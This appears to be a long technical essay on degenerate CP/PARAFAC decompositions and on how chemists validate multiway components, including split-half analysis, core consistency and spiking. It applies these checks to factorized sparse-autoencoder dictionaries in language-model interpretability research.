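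Components can diverge even when the fit remains poor, because the limit that the error approaches need not be zero. *Explicit CANDECOMP/PARAFAC solutions for a contrived 2 x 2 x 2 array* (ten Berge, Kiers and de Leeuw, 1988) shows this for an array contrived by Kruskal, Harshman and Lundy, where the sum of squared errors approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Krijnen, Dijkstra and Stegeman showed that when there is no best fit, some components grow without limit as the fitting algorithm runs, the loading vectors in each mode become nearly linearly dependent, and the error falls more and more slowly (explained in Stegeman and De Lathauwer, 2011, *Are diverging CP components always nearly proportional?*).

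*Construction and analysis of degenerate PARAFAC models* (Paatero, 2000) builds families of such arrays from simple formulas. One family approaches the standard array much faster than the sequence above, with an error of 0.0025 when the components have length 10. Moderate cancellation can therefore be enough for an almost perfect fit.

Paatero's construction also shows that a tiny measurement error can create or remove a best fit. Suppose neuron 2 responds to blue circles with strength h. If h is 0.01, two components of length about 5 fit the array exactly, and they are unique by Kruskal's condition. If h is 0.0001, the exact fit needs components of length about 50. If h is zero or negative, there is no exact fit and, by de Silva and Lim's theorem, no best fit.

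De Silva and Lim object to settling for a good fit when no best fit exists, because it is then unclear what the good fit approximates. The computation is also unstable, since the components depend on when the algorithm stops. *Guarantees for existence of a best canonical polyadic approximation* (2021) describes the near-optimal fits as destructive interference between signals of unlimited size and reports that the instability extends to nearby arrays.

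### When the axes turn

A degenerate fit can be a useful sign that CP is the wrong kind of model. In *How 3-MFA data can cause degenerate PARAFAC solutions, among other relationships* (1988), Kruskal, Harshman and Lundy stated that fitting CP to data from a Tucker model can produce degeneracy. The standard array is an example. Paatero writes it as a Tucker model with two loading vectors per mode and only three nonzero core weights, all equal to 1, and suggests that this may describe the array better than CP components that grow without limit.

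*An annotated Bibliography of Articles on Degenerate Solutions or Decompositions* (Harshman, 2004) describes two tests that Harshman and Lundy published in 1984. In the first, they took real datasets that had produced degenerate fits and removed everything except the variation a Tucker model could represent. The filtered data produced the same degenerate fits. In the second, they generated artificial data with and without this kind of variation, and only the data with it produced degenerate fits.

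CP's axes cannot turn from slice to slice, but Harshman shows that CP can mimic turning by shearing the loadings in one mode, which tilts one axis towards another, and applying the opposite shear in a second mode. If the shear has strength σ and the slice stretches the axes by w₁ and w₂, the combined effect tilts one axis by σ(w₁ − w₂).

A shear of 0.41 with stretches of 1.3 and 0.77 gives a tilt of about 0.22. With stretches of only 1.01 and 0.99, a tilt of about 0.25 takes a shear of 12.7. The closer the axes come to turning without stretching, the stronger the shear has to be. If they only turn, no finite shear is strong enough and the loadings diverge.

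In Harshman's example with real data, 40 people rated 15 television programmes on 16 scales. A two-component fit was well behaved, but a three-component fit had two components that nearly cancelled each other. Requiring the programmes' loadings to be uncorrelated gave three readable components: humour, sensitivity and violence.

The PFCORE procedure then estimated a Tucker core from these components. The result showed that some raters found violent programmes funnier and others found them less funny. The angle between humour and violence therefore differed from person to person, which CP does not allow. The cancelling components still contained the information about humour and sensitivity, since after a suitable linear transformation they matched the readable versions with correlations above 0.99.

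The Tucker explanation may still be incomplete. Harshman notes that Zijlstra and Kiers found degenerate fits even with an extended model whose components were supposed to include all the Tucker variation, though that model may not always fit as well as a full Tucker model. Zijlstra and Kiers also found degeneracy in several other models with unique solutions, and argued that models without unique solutions cannot show it. The uniqueness that makes CP attractive therefore brings a risk of degeneracy.

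### Swamps and surplus components

Components can also cancel temporarily before the fit reaches a good solution. Mitchell and Burdick called these episodes "swamps" and, according to Harshman, saw them in a quarter to a third of 64 simulated chemical datasets. Progress nearly stopped, sometimes for thousands of steps, before the components separated again.

Paatero reproduced this with a 2 × 2 × 2 array that two components fit exactly. The standard algorithm, alternating least squares, adjusts one mode at a time. It took 340 steps to get past a region of degenerate arrays and about 4,400 more to cover half the remaining distance. An algorithm that penalised large loadings got as close in 53 steps as the standard one did in 11,000. When Paatero moved the starting point and the solution slightly, both algorithms got stuck and their components kept diverging, although an exact solution still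 existed. Paatero's remedy is to restart from different random values.

Cancellation can also occur because the analyst fits too many components. If the data contain a single component u and the analyst fits two, 10u and −9u fit exactly, but so do ½u and ½u. The large coefficients therefore do not improve the fit. With noisy data, the distinction between cancellation that improves the fit and cancellation that does not is less clear, because the extra component can fit some of the noise.

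| Explanation | What happens to the components | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The data have Tucker-type structure | They keep growing, and the error keeps falling slightly | Several new starts, then a Tucker model |
| The algorithm is in a swamp | They grow and later shrink | A longer run or a new start |
| The fit has too many components | Their size makes little difference to the error | One component fewer |

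The television data show why the last row needs care. The cancellation appeared when the researchers added a third component. That component described violence, and the problem was that its relation to humour changed, so dismissing it as surplus would have been a mistake.

### What the usual cures hide

The simplest way to prevent cancellation is to require the loading vectors in one mode to be at right angles to each other. The components are then also at right angles, so their squared lengths add to the squared length of the whole fit. No component can be longer than the whole fit, and a best fit always exists.

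On the standard array, this produces two components of length 1.14 that look normal. They account for 87% of the sum of squares, compared with 99% for the cancelling pair at n = 10. The table shows each fit's predicted responses, with the constraint applied to the colour loadings.

| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, actual | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
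| Neuron 1, cancelling fit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 1, right-angle fit | 0 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Neuron 2, actual | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2, cancelling fit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Neuron 2, right-angle fit | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The constrained fit wrongly shows neuron 2 responding to blue circles. The constraint has removed the cancellation, but two components still can't describe the array, and the evidence is now in the fit's errors.

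Harshman is more positive about the constraint. In Harshman and Lundy's experience with real and simulated data, it lowered the fit by a few percentage points and approximately recovered the true factors. That is a good reason to use it when the true factors are close to uncorrelated. But in the television study, the researchers could not tell from the constrained components alone that raters disagreed about violence and humour. They learned that from the Tucker core they estimated afterwards.

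Requiring all loadings to be non-negative also prevents cancellation, because the components can then only add to each other. Lim and Comon (2009), in *Nonnegative approximations of nonnegative tensors*, prove that a best fit always exists under this constraint. In chemistry the constraint often has a physical basis. *PARAFAC-Assisted Excitation–Emission Matrix Fluorescence for Minimal-Preparation Co-Determination of Norfloxacin and Metoclopramide* measures two drugs in urine and applies the constraint in all three modes because concentrations and spectra cannot be negative. It also treats low core consistency, a measure of how closely the components follow the CP pattern, as a sign that a model has too many components, and rejects such models.

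Activations and atoms can have negative entries, so the physical argument does not apply to neural networks. Requiring nonnegative loadings in only some of the modes does not rule out cancellation. In the example of the neuron that adds colour and shape, every colour and shape loading is positive, but the components still cancel because one neuron loading is negative.

A third option is to penalize large loadings, as Paatero's faster algorithm does. The penalty helps the fit get through swamps, and the analyst can then remove it. But if no best fit exists, the components will grow again as the penalty shrinks, so their size depends on the penalty the analyst chose.

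### Looking for hidden cancellation in a dictionary

The results above concern arrays of data, so applying them to factorized dictionaries is an inference from this algebra. PolySAE's quadratic term is the clearest case. Training keeps its 64 weight vectors at right angles to each other, so the components of its interaction array cannot diverge and cancel, regardless of the activations.

The constraint also requires every output dimension to use the same 64 perpendicular axes for its interactions. The strengths of these axes can vary between dimensions, but their directions cannot. If the directions do vary in a language model, the only sign of this in PolySAE would be a larger reconstruction error. Koromilas and colleagues describe the low-rank form itself as "a strong inductive bias on how features may combine". Well-behaved components are not evidence that this bias suits the model. Error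 rose slightly when they added the right-angle constraint on GPT-2 Small, which might be due to such a misfit or just to harder training.

Even this constraint does not rule out cancellation on real tokens. Suppose two latents s and c are nearly always equal when active. The squares s² and c² come from perpendicular weight vectors, but a decoder could multiply them by 100 and −100 along the same direction, so that their contributions almost cancel on every token. Training fits the interaction array only through its effect on reconstructions, much as a regression fits its coefficients through their predictions. *CP Degeneracy in Tensor Regression* (2020) studies the missing-optimum problem for regression and proposes ways to avoid it.

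Components can cancel in KronSAE too. Its pre-latents are never negative, but its atoms can have negative entries, so two pairs in one head can be active together and have nearly opposite atoms.

A researcher can check for cancellation by adding the squared lengths of the components' contributions to a reconstruction and dividing by the squared length of their sum. The ratio is 1 if the contributions are at right angles. In the standard example, it is 67 at n = 10 and about 6,700 at n = 100. For PolySAE, this calculation has to use contributions on real tokens, because the ratio for the interaction array itself is always 1.

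Cosines between pairs of components help locate the cancellation, but they can miss cancellation among three or more components. Stegeman and De Lathauwer prove that two diverging components always become proportional and that three almost always do. They also construct an exception in which the loadings in one mode can approach (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). No two of these are parallel, but the third is the sum of the first two. Such cases can be detected from the smallest singular value of the loading matrix, which approaches zero when the columns are scaled to length one.

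The errors deserve as much attention as the components. In the right-angle fit above, the largest error is neuron 2's false response to blue circles. For a dictionary, the equivalent check is to group reconstruction errors by which latents are active together and look for combinations whose errors consistently point in one direction.

The most direct check is to refit without the constraint, from several starting points, and see whether the error falls and the components begin to cancel. One could also adapt PFCORE to PolySAE by keeping its 64 weighted sums fixed and letting the decoder use products of different sums as well as squares. This adds 2,016 products, each with its own output direction, or about 1.5 million parameters on GPT-2 Small. If these products reduce the error on new texts by much more than the same number of randomly chosen cubic terms do, the squares alone were too restrictive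 to describe the activations.

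## How do chemists check that multiway components are real?

Components that nearly cancel are a warning sign, but a decomposition can be wrong without them. Chemists have long dealt with this problem because they use CP decompositions, which they call PARAFAC, to identify substances dissolved in liquids. *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC* (Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 70% of the 238 studies that applied PARAFAC to real data in 2011 and 2012 used it on fluorescence. A physical law predicts the form of fluorescence data, and chemists can often measure the suspected substances separately.

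### A law that multiplies

A fluorescent substance absorbs light at some wavelengths and emits light at longer ones. An instrument shines light into a sample at one excitation wavelength after another and records how much light the sample emits at each emission wavelength. This gives one table per sample, and the tables of several samples form an array of samples × emission wavelengths × excitation wavelengths.

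In a dilute solution, the light from one substance is approximately a product:

signal = concentration × absorption at the excitation wavelength × emission at the emission wavelength

Doubling the concentration doubles every entry in the table. Changing the excitation wavelength changes how much light the substance absorbs, but not the shape of its emission spectrum. Each substance therefore contributes one rank-one component, and the contributions of substances that don't interact add up. Each component's loading vectors represent the substance's relative concentrations, emission spectrum and absorption spectrum.

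The law holds only under certain conditions, and chemists often have to correct their data first. A sample absorbs some of the light on its way in and out, which distorts the signal by more than 6% wherever the absorbance exceeds 0.05 in a standard one-centimetre cell. More than 97% of 554 surveyed Swedish lakes needed a correction for this at 250 nanometres. Scattered light also forms diagonal bands in the table that a few products cannot describe, so analysts cut the bands out. Murphy and colleagues add that two substances must not have identical spectra or vary in exact proportion across the samples, because the resulting parallel loadings would violate Kruskal's condition.

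A standard test case, described in rrcov3way's *Amino acids fluorescence data*, is a set of five laboratory samples with different amounts of the amino acids tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine. Each sample is measured at 201 emission and 61 excitation wavelengths, so the array has 61,305 entries, while a three-component model has only 801 numbers. The algorithm receives no information about the amino acids, but the analyst knows what the samples contain and can compare the components with that. *Photochemistry Illuminates Ubiquitous Organic Matter Fluorescence Spectra* (Murphy, Timko and colleagues, 2018) explains that, for known mixtures like this one, PARAFAC can recover the pure spectra and the concentrations if the data obey the law and the analyst chooses the right number of components.

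### Residuals and random starts

When a mixture is unknown, the analyst usually starts by checking the residuals, which are the data minus the fit. If the model has captured all the systematic variation, the residuals look random. A leftover peak suggests a missing component. A peak next to a trough often means the model is using two or more poorly fitting components to describe one real peak.

Residuals are less useful for detecting surplus components, because an extra component can only reduce the error. They can also miss a component that blends two substances. Suppose two substances have the same excitation spectrum c but different emission spectra b₁ and b₂, and every sample contains twice as much of the first as of the second. If they fluoresce equally strongly, each sample's table is a multiple of

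2(b₁ ⊗ c) + (b₂ ⊗ c) = (2b₁ + b₂) ⊗ c

One component fits these data exactly and leaves no residuals, but its emission spectrum belongs to neither substance.

Next, chemists repeat the fit from different random starting values. Murphy and colleagues (2018) ran each model 50 times and kept the run with the lowest error. Runs that end with a higher error got stuck in a local minimum. If several runs reach the same error with different components, the data do not determine the components. But agreement between runs does not show that the components are real. In the example with two substances, every successful run returns the same blend.

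### Split-half analysis

Split-half analysis tests whether the components depend on the particular samples. The analyst fits the model separately to each half of the samples and compares the components. An early worked example is Harshman and DeSarbo (1984), *An Application of PARAFAC to a Small Sample Problem*. This marketing study aimed to choose a celebrity to advertise a given car, using 34 people's ratings of 25 cars and celebrities on 39 scales.

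Harshman and DeSarbo preferred a three-component solution and named the components "Flashy", "Mature/Conservative" and "Feminine-Soft-Smooth". With more than three, some components became highly correlated. They checked the components' reliability with split halves and also used other diagnostics. In a catalogue of such checks from the same year, Harshman judged that reliability tests, including split-half analysis, were probably the most important.

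The method can reveal extra components because they tend to fit noise, which differs between the halves. In a simulated example from the software library TensorLy, the data had four true components, and agreement between the halves dropped sharply when the model had five.

How much a successful test proves depends on how the analyst splits the data. Murphy and colleagues had 224 water samples from four surveys of San Francisco Bay, made in February, April, July and October 2006. They divided the samples into four groups, A to D, and compared AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. When they spread the samples from each survey evenly over the groups, the six-component models from all the halves were very similar. They then made each survey its own group, which is a harder test because the halves come from different seasons. The agreement was somewhat worse, but good enough to suggest that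 the main components did not change with the seasons.

Murphy and colleagues point out that two similar halves can also lead to the same wrong solution. In the two-substance example, any split gives the same blend because the ratio is the same in every sample. A split that put samples with different ratios in different halves would expose the mistake, but the analyst would have to suspect which samples those were.

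The measure of agreement can also be too lenient. Chemists usually compare spectra with Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two loading vectors, and count a value above 0.95 as a good match. *Emerging patterns in the global distribution of dissolved organic matter fluorescence* (Wünsch, Bro and colleagues, 2019) warns that emission spectra often score highly even when their peaks are more than 15 nanometres apart. For two bell-shaped spectra with a standard deviation of 40 nanometres, the coefficient is still 0.965 when their peaks are 15 nanometres apart. The paper therefore introduces a stricter measure that subtracts penalties for differences in peak position and area.

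### Core consistency

Splitting needs many samples, but core consistency can be calculated from a single fit. Bro and Kiers (2003), in *A new efficient method for determining the number of components in PARAFAC models*, proposed it as a way to choose the number of components. It tests whether the loading vectors would fit much better if they could combine freely, as in a Tucker model:

1. The analyst fits a CP model with R components and keeps its loading vectors.
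2. With these vectors fixed, the analyst finds the Tucker core G that fits the data best.
3. The analyst compares G with the core T that CP assumes, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

core consistency = 100 × (1 − ‖G − T‖² / R)

Here ‖G − T‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of G and T. A score of 100 means that free combinations would not improve the fit.

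The standard example of degeneracy shows what the measure can detect. Its two components were n(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n) and −n x⊗x⊗x. If we multiply the weights n and −n into the loadings of the third mode, the best core reproduces the array exactly and has these entries:

| Loading vectors combined (modes 1, 2, 3) | CP assumes | Best core |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 |
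| 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1 |
| The other three | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences are 1, 4, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so the core consistency is 100 × (1 − 8/2) = −300. It is −300 for every n, even n = 1,000, where the fit is almost perfect. Some software can divide by the sum of the squared entries of G instead of by R, as Helwig notes in *corcondia*, the manual page for one such program. That sum is 12 here, which gives a score of 33, so scores are comparable only if they use the same formula.

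TLViz's *Core consistency*, a software tutorial, reports a core consistency score of 99.8 for the amino acid data with three components and a score below zero with four. The fourth component has to fit noise, which does not have the form of a product, so free combinations of the components' factors describe it better.

Core consistency is much less useful for detecting too few components. With one component, the core has a single entry, which can only rescale the component. The best fit already has the right scale, so the score is always 100. The single product that wrongly described a neuron adding colour and shape would therefore score 100, and so would the blend of two substances.

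The score can also be too low, especially for models with many components. Suppose the diagonal of G is perfect but every other entry is 0.05 instead of 0. The score is 98 with three components, 75 with ten and about 0 with twenty, because the number of off-diagonal entries grows much faster than R. In *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?*, Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan (2023) conclude that the score is too conservative for fluorescence data from food and drink, and advise analysts to check whether the spectra make chemical sense.

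### Pure spectra and known additions

Chemists check whether a component's spectra look like those of a single substance. An emission spectrum normally has one distinct peak, lies at longer wavelengths than the excitation spectrum and overlaps with it by less than about 50 nanometres. Neither spectrum should change abruptly. A component that doesn't meet these criteria is suspicious, but a blend of two similar substances may well meet them.

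Comparing a component's spectrum with that of the pure substance is a more specific check. The online collection OMLC has a spectrum of tryptophan measured in water, without other amino acids and without factorization. In the example with two substances, this comparison could show that 2b₁ + b₂ matches neither b₁ nor b₂. However, a match does not prove identity, because different substances can have similar spectra. Wünsch and colleagues show that the emission spectra of salicylic acid and ferulic acid would count as interchangeable by the usual threshold of 0.95.

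The analyst can also add a known amount of the suspected substance to a sample. If adding 1 milligram per litre raises a component's strength from 40 to 60, each milligram per litre contributes 20, so the original sample contained 2 milligrams per litre. The component's spectra and the other components should not change. If the component is a blend, 2b₁ + b₂, adding only the first substance changes the ratio, and the blend no longer fits.

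Without such a calibration, the strength of a component is a poor guide to how much of a substance is present. At the wavelength it absorbs best, tryptophan absorbs about 29 times as much light as the same concentration of phenylalanine, and it re-emits 12% of the photons it absorbs, compared with 2.2% for phenylalanine in the OMLC collection. Together, these differences make tryptophan about 150 times as bright.

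Chemists have used known substances successfully in complicated mixtures. *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2014) measured the same three amino acids in cell cultures and human plasma, even though three unknown substances also fluoresced. Earlier work on beet sugar had found four components and identified two as tyrosine and tryptophan. *Multi-way chemometrics for mathematical separation of fluorescent colorants and colour precursors* (Baunsgaard, Andersson and colleagues, 2000) checked these results with liquid chromatography, which physically separates the substances in a sample.

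### The dispute over organic matter

These checks are much harder for dissolved organic matter, the complex mixture of carbon compounds in rivers, lakes and seas. Researchers use PARAFAC to trace where this material comes from and how it breaks down, but they have no list of the fluorescent substances in it.

Ishii and Boyer, in *Behavior of reoccurring PARAFAC components in fluorescent dissolved organic matter*, identified three components that recurred across 53 studies. But two-thirds of the studies published between 2003 and 2010 found fewer than seven components, and natural waters presumably contain far more fluorescent substances than that. So at least some components must represent groups of substances, or the models must be missing many substances.

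Critics also doubt that the data have the form PARAFAC assumes. They argue that much of the fluorescence at long wavelengths depends on electrons moving between different parts of the organic material. The strength of this interaction would vary from sample to sample, and so could the spectra. If they did, the signal would no longer be a sum of fixed products, and the components would have no chemical meaning. *Chromophoric Dissolved Organic Matter (CDOM)* argues that a large fraction of PARAFAC papers on organic matter have misinterpreted their components, and proposes testing the components by chemically altering selected groups of atoms in the material.

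Attempts to link components to molecules have also been inconclusive. Stubbins, Lapierre and colleagues (2014), in *What's in an EEM?*, compared six components with the molecular formulas they detected in river water from Quebec. Between 39 and 572 formulas rose and fell with each component, and many belonged to compounds that are very unlikely to fluoresce. Substances that enter the river from the same source vary together, so these correlations do not show which molecules produce the light, and a component's strength reveals little about its identity.

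The strongest evidence in favour of the components comes from the 2018 study by Murphy and colleagues. Instead of pooling water from many places, they put each sample under artificial sunlight for 20 hours and measured it every 20 minutes. Different fluorescent substances fade at different rates, so one sample provides the independent variation that PARAFAC needs. The researchers made 35 datasets from 20 samples, which ranged from Amazonian lakes to Antarctica and the deep Atlantic, and modelled each dataset separately. (Fifteen of the 35 came from repeated experiments on one reference material.)

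Four components explained over 99.9% of the variation in every dataset. Their emission peaks lay close to 400, 420, 450 and 520 nanometres. The last three each faded in two phases, and the rate of the slower phase was similar wherever the water came from:

| Component | Slow fading rate per hour | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 420 nm | 0.010 | 69 hours |
| 450 nm | 0.027 | 26 hours |
| 520 nm | 0.021 | 33 hours |

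This is a much harder test than splitting one dataset in half, because the components recurred in very different waters and their fading rates are a second property that the spectra alone would not predict. The components also resembled those from an earlier study by Wünsch, Murphy and Stedmon (2017), which separated the molecules by size instead of by how they fade. This agreement would be surprising if interactions changed the spectra greatly from sample to sample.

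Even so, Murphy and colleagues write that the structural origin of the four spectra is unknown. Each could come from one very common type of molecule or from a pool of compounds with nearly identical spectra and fading behaviour. The 400-nanometre component was clearly a mixture, because a shoulder in its spectrum varied between samples and the researchers could split the component in two in some datasets.

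Their results also suggest how a blend could pass the usual checks. In a database of 73 published datasets, about 70% had no close match for the 450- or the 520-nanometre component, but had a single component with properties in between. The two components fade at similar rates, so their strengths are highly correlated in water exposed to sunlight, and a model with too few components merges them. Relying on core consistency would make this mistake more likely, because models with highly correlated components get low scores.

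A year later, Wünsch and colleagues compared 90 published models with a total of 478 components. On average, each component closely matched about four others in the database, and 94% had a gap between absorbed and emitted energy typical of pure fluorescent compounds. But the origin of the water did not explain which models resembled each other. Models tended to match those with a similar number of components, especially components that emit visible light. Shared choices of instrument and wavelengths may also have contributed. A 2017 conference abstract, *Fifteen years of PARAFAC application to organic matter fluorescence*, likewise reports that the choice of wavelengths decisively affected the spectra.

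So the same components can recur across studies because they are real, because of the analysts' choices, or both. Fitting a separate model to each sample, as in the 2018 study, reduces the influence of pooling different waters but doesn't remove the effect of fitting four components every time.

Recent studies still rely mainly on replication. *Contrasting salinity regimes reshape microbe–DOM coupling and reduce recalcitrant dissolved organic carbon* (2026) used split-half analysis and residuals to judge whether its model was robust. *Deciphering CO2 flux and fluorescent DOM origins in the carbon cycle* (2025), a study of Kaptai Lake, added a comparison with the database of published spectra and called this "further external validation". A match in the database shows that a component agrees with one from another study's PARAFAC model, but it identifies a substance only if someone has identified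 that other component by independent means.

Direct chemical tests can reveal more about such labels. *New light on a dark subject* examined an existing model whose components researchers had used to infer whether organic matter was oxidised or reduced. The study treated 54 water samples from 11 places in ways meant to change that state. If the interpretation was correct, the components should have responded as it predicted. A split-half test cannot check a label this way, because both halves would support the label equally well.

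### Recordings from brains

Neuroscientists use the same decomposition, but they have no law like the one for fluorescence to justify it. Williams, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales through Tensor Component Analysis*, arranged recordings as neurons × time within a trial × trials. Each component is a group of neurons with a shared time course, which grows or shrinks from trial to trial. In mice running through a maze, several components followed the starting position, the chosen arm or the reward, although the algorithm had no access to these labels. This is useful outside evidence that the components are real, but the time course need not stay fixed across trials. If the same neurons respond a little later on some trials, CP needs extra components to describe one event. Harshman, Hong and Lundy (2003),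 in *Shifted factor analysis*, had already modified the model to allow for such shifts, and found that the modified model recovers the components only if they shift independently. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, instead require a fixed profile in only one mode and allow any pattern across the other two, which loses some of CP's uniqueness.

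Experiments can partly make up for the missing law. Harshman and Lundy reanalysed a study of how the two halves of the brain control the hands during various tasks, and found two components that appeared to correspond to the influences the experimenters had manipulated. The experimenters knew what they had changed before anyone fitted a model, much as a chemist knows what went into a test mixture.

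### What could serve as a pure spectrum for a network?

A pure substance's spectrum is a useful check because it is measured independently of the factorization and the substance behaves nearly the same way in the mixture. For neural networks, the closest equivalent of the amino acid mixtures is a transformer trained on synthetic data, because its designers know the correct beliefs in advance. Researchers can use such a model to test whether a method recovers known factors, but not to determine which factors a language model has.

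A researcher could try to isolate a factor by choosing inputs that contain nothing else, as Anders and colleagues did in their toy model by presenting a colour without a shape. This is rarely possible in language, since a sentence can't contain the role of subject without a word that fills it. Even where it is possible, a network may represent a word differently by itself than in a sentence, just as organic molecules may fluoresce differently when mixed with others. It is easier to do the equivalent of adding a known amount, which is to change one word and see whether only the expected component changes. This checks the response to a known change in the input, but a component can respond correctly even if no later layer uses it.

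The network's own weights could also serve as a reference, as in Apollo Research's example of ten neurons that approximate x². Unlike a library spectrum, the weights also give evidence about what the model uses. But in a large layer, separating the computations that share neurons requires another decomposition, which makes its own assumptions.

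## Which tests separate structure the model uses from structure that merely fits?

Researchers who study neural networks can't compare a component with a known pure sample, as chemists can, but they can rule out other explanations of a good fit one at a time, using a different test for each. A dictionary may look compositional because the method makes every result look that way, or because researchers didn't test a simpler description fairly. The structure may also be present in the activations even though later layers don't use it.

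### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Analyses that were standard then found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar false positives, and that researchers should test their methods on systems that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for.

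*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on randomized copies. To make the copies, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activate each latent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores from the trained and randomized networks overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

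The score does measure something, because it fell almost to chance in a further control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Latents in the randomized networks probably respond to the identity of the token, which survives random layers. Most of them responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas latents in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find any.

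Controls for a factorized dictionary rule out different explanations depending on what they randomize. An untrained dictionary shows what its architecture imposes, as it did for the correlations within KronSAE's heads. A network with random weights shows what the text contributes. Even random attention mixes some of the previous token into the current one, so a dictionary might find a pair for "New" and "York" in a network that has learned nothing. Randomizing everything except the embeddings shows how much the embeddings alone can explain.

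*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but this control is uninformative for KronSAE and PolySAE. Their weights can rotate with the activations, so their best possible fit stays the same.

A more specific control is to shuffle the pairings. Suppose a researcher has the average activation for every combination of ten colours and ten shapes, and fits a model with one vector per colour and one per shape. The researcher then shuffles the colour labels separately within each shape and refits the model. This keeps all the activations but destroys the correspondence between red squares and red circles.

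In the toy factored representation, red minus blue is (1, −1, 0, 0) for both shapes. If we swap the labels of the two circles, this difference becomes (−1, 1, 0, 0) for circles, and the additive model no longer fits. In the joint representation, swapping the labels doesn't change the fit, because the color differences didn't match across shapes in the first place. If the real labels fit better than all 20 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

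### Giving other descriptions a fair chance

A product dictionary should be tested on new data against a flat dictionary and an additive one that have the same number of weights, the same L0 and the same training text. Even then, a product dictionary can have a small error when the model doesn't multiply, just as a single product almost fitted the neuron that adds colour and shape.

Withholding one combination is a harder test. That neuron responds with 1 to a red square and with 2 to a red circle or a blue square. A sum and a product both fit these three responses exactly, but for the blue circle the sum predicts 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and the product predicts 2 × 2 / 1 = 4. The actual response is 3, as the sum predicts. A flat dictionary makes no prediction because it has no atom for the withheld combination.

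This is another form of the subtraction test when applied to whole activations. If we add the activations for a red circle and a blue square, then subtract the activation for a red square, the result correctly predicts the activation for a blue circle in the factored representation but not in the joint one.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to synthetic activations with known factors. In the simplest case, the training data pairs factor 1 with factor 2 and factor 2 with factor 3, while the test data pairs factor 1 with factor 3. A classifier for factor 1 that actually detects factor 2 will fail this test.

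When a slow algorithm used the true dictionary to solve for each input's sparse code separately, accuracy on new combinations was about 97% with up to 10,000 factors. Codes from SAEs had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the slow algorithm did not help, so the main problem was the SAE's atoms. With up to 500 factors, a classical dictionary-learning method did better than a linear probe (92% against 83%), but it fell behind with more.

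The factors were present in all of these experiments. A dictionary's failure on new combinations is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks factors, unless the same method succeeds on synthetic data of similar size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues add that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) studied a less artificial case, the prompt embeddings of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*. They listed concepts such as "blond hair" and "on horseback" in advance and used about 1,500 prompts to learn what each one contributes. Each concept makes the same contribution wherever it occurs, so this is an additive dictionary with one vector per concept.

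The researchers then swapped brown hair for blond in scenes where the training data had no blond characters with blue eyes. Hair colour changed correctly in all of the 50-plus images they inspected, although other details sometimes changed too. This is good evidence that hair colour is roughly additive in these embeddings. But the researchers supplied the concepts themselves and say hair colour may be an easy case.

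### Borrowing from the chemists

Split-half analysis carries over best if the two halves contain different combinations. With nine colours and nine shapes, a researcher could divide the 81 pairs so that every colour occurs with four or five shapes in each half, and train a dictionary on each half. An atom that responds only to red squares can appear in at most one of the two dictionaries, so atoms that appear in both must represent something broader. But the odd three-atom dictionary would also pass this test, because its "red square" atom is also active on red circles. Agreement between the halves therefore shows that the structure does not depend on particular combinations, but it does not show that the atoms are unique.

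The reasoning behind core consistency suggests another refit. For an additive dictionary, a researcher could keep the colour and shape latents fixed, add a separate atom for every pair, and measure how much the error on new data falls. KronSAE already has an atom for every pair, so the researcher would instead replace each atom with the sum of a vector for its base and a vector for its extension, and measure how much the error rises. If the error hardly changes, the activations give no reason to store the pairs separately. As with core consistency, this result would not show that the parts themselves are right.

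### Changing one factor and then both

None of these tests involves the model's later layers, so the next step is to change the factors and measure the output. Suppose four prompts differ only in a colour word and a shape word, and a researcher measures how much each change raises the model's preference for one answer.

| | Original shape | New shape |
|---|---|---|
| Original colour | 0 | 1.2 |
| New colour | 1.0 | 2.2 |

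The interaction is the effect of changing both, minus the effect of changing only the colour, minus the effect of changing only the shape, plus the value for changing neither. Here it is 2.2 − 1.0 − 1.2 + 0 = 0, so the effects are additive. If changing both had an effect of 3.5 instead, the interaction would be 1.3.

This result depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the numbers in the table are log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability and the combined probability of all other answers. The four probabilities are then 50%, 73%, 77% and 90%, and the same calculation gives an interaction of −10 percentage points. If the answer instead starts with log-odds of −4, the same additive effects produce probabilities of 1.8%, 4.7%, 5.7% and 14.2%, and the interaction is about +5.5 points.

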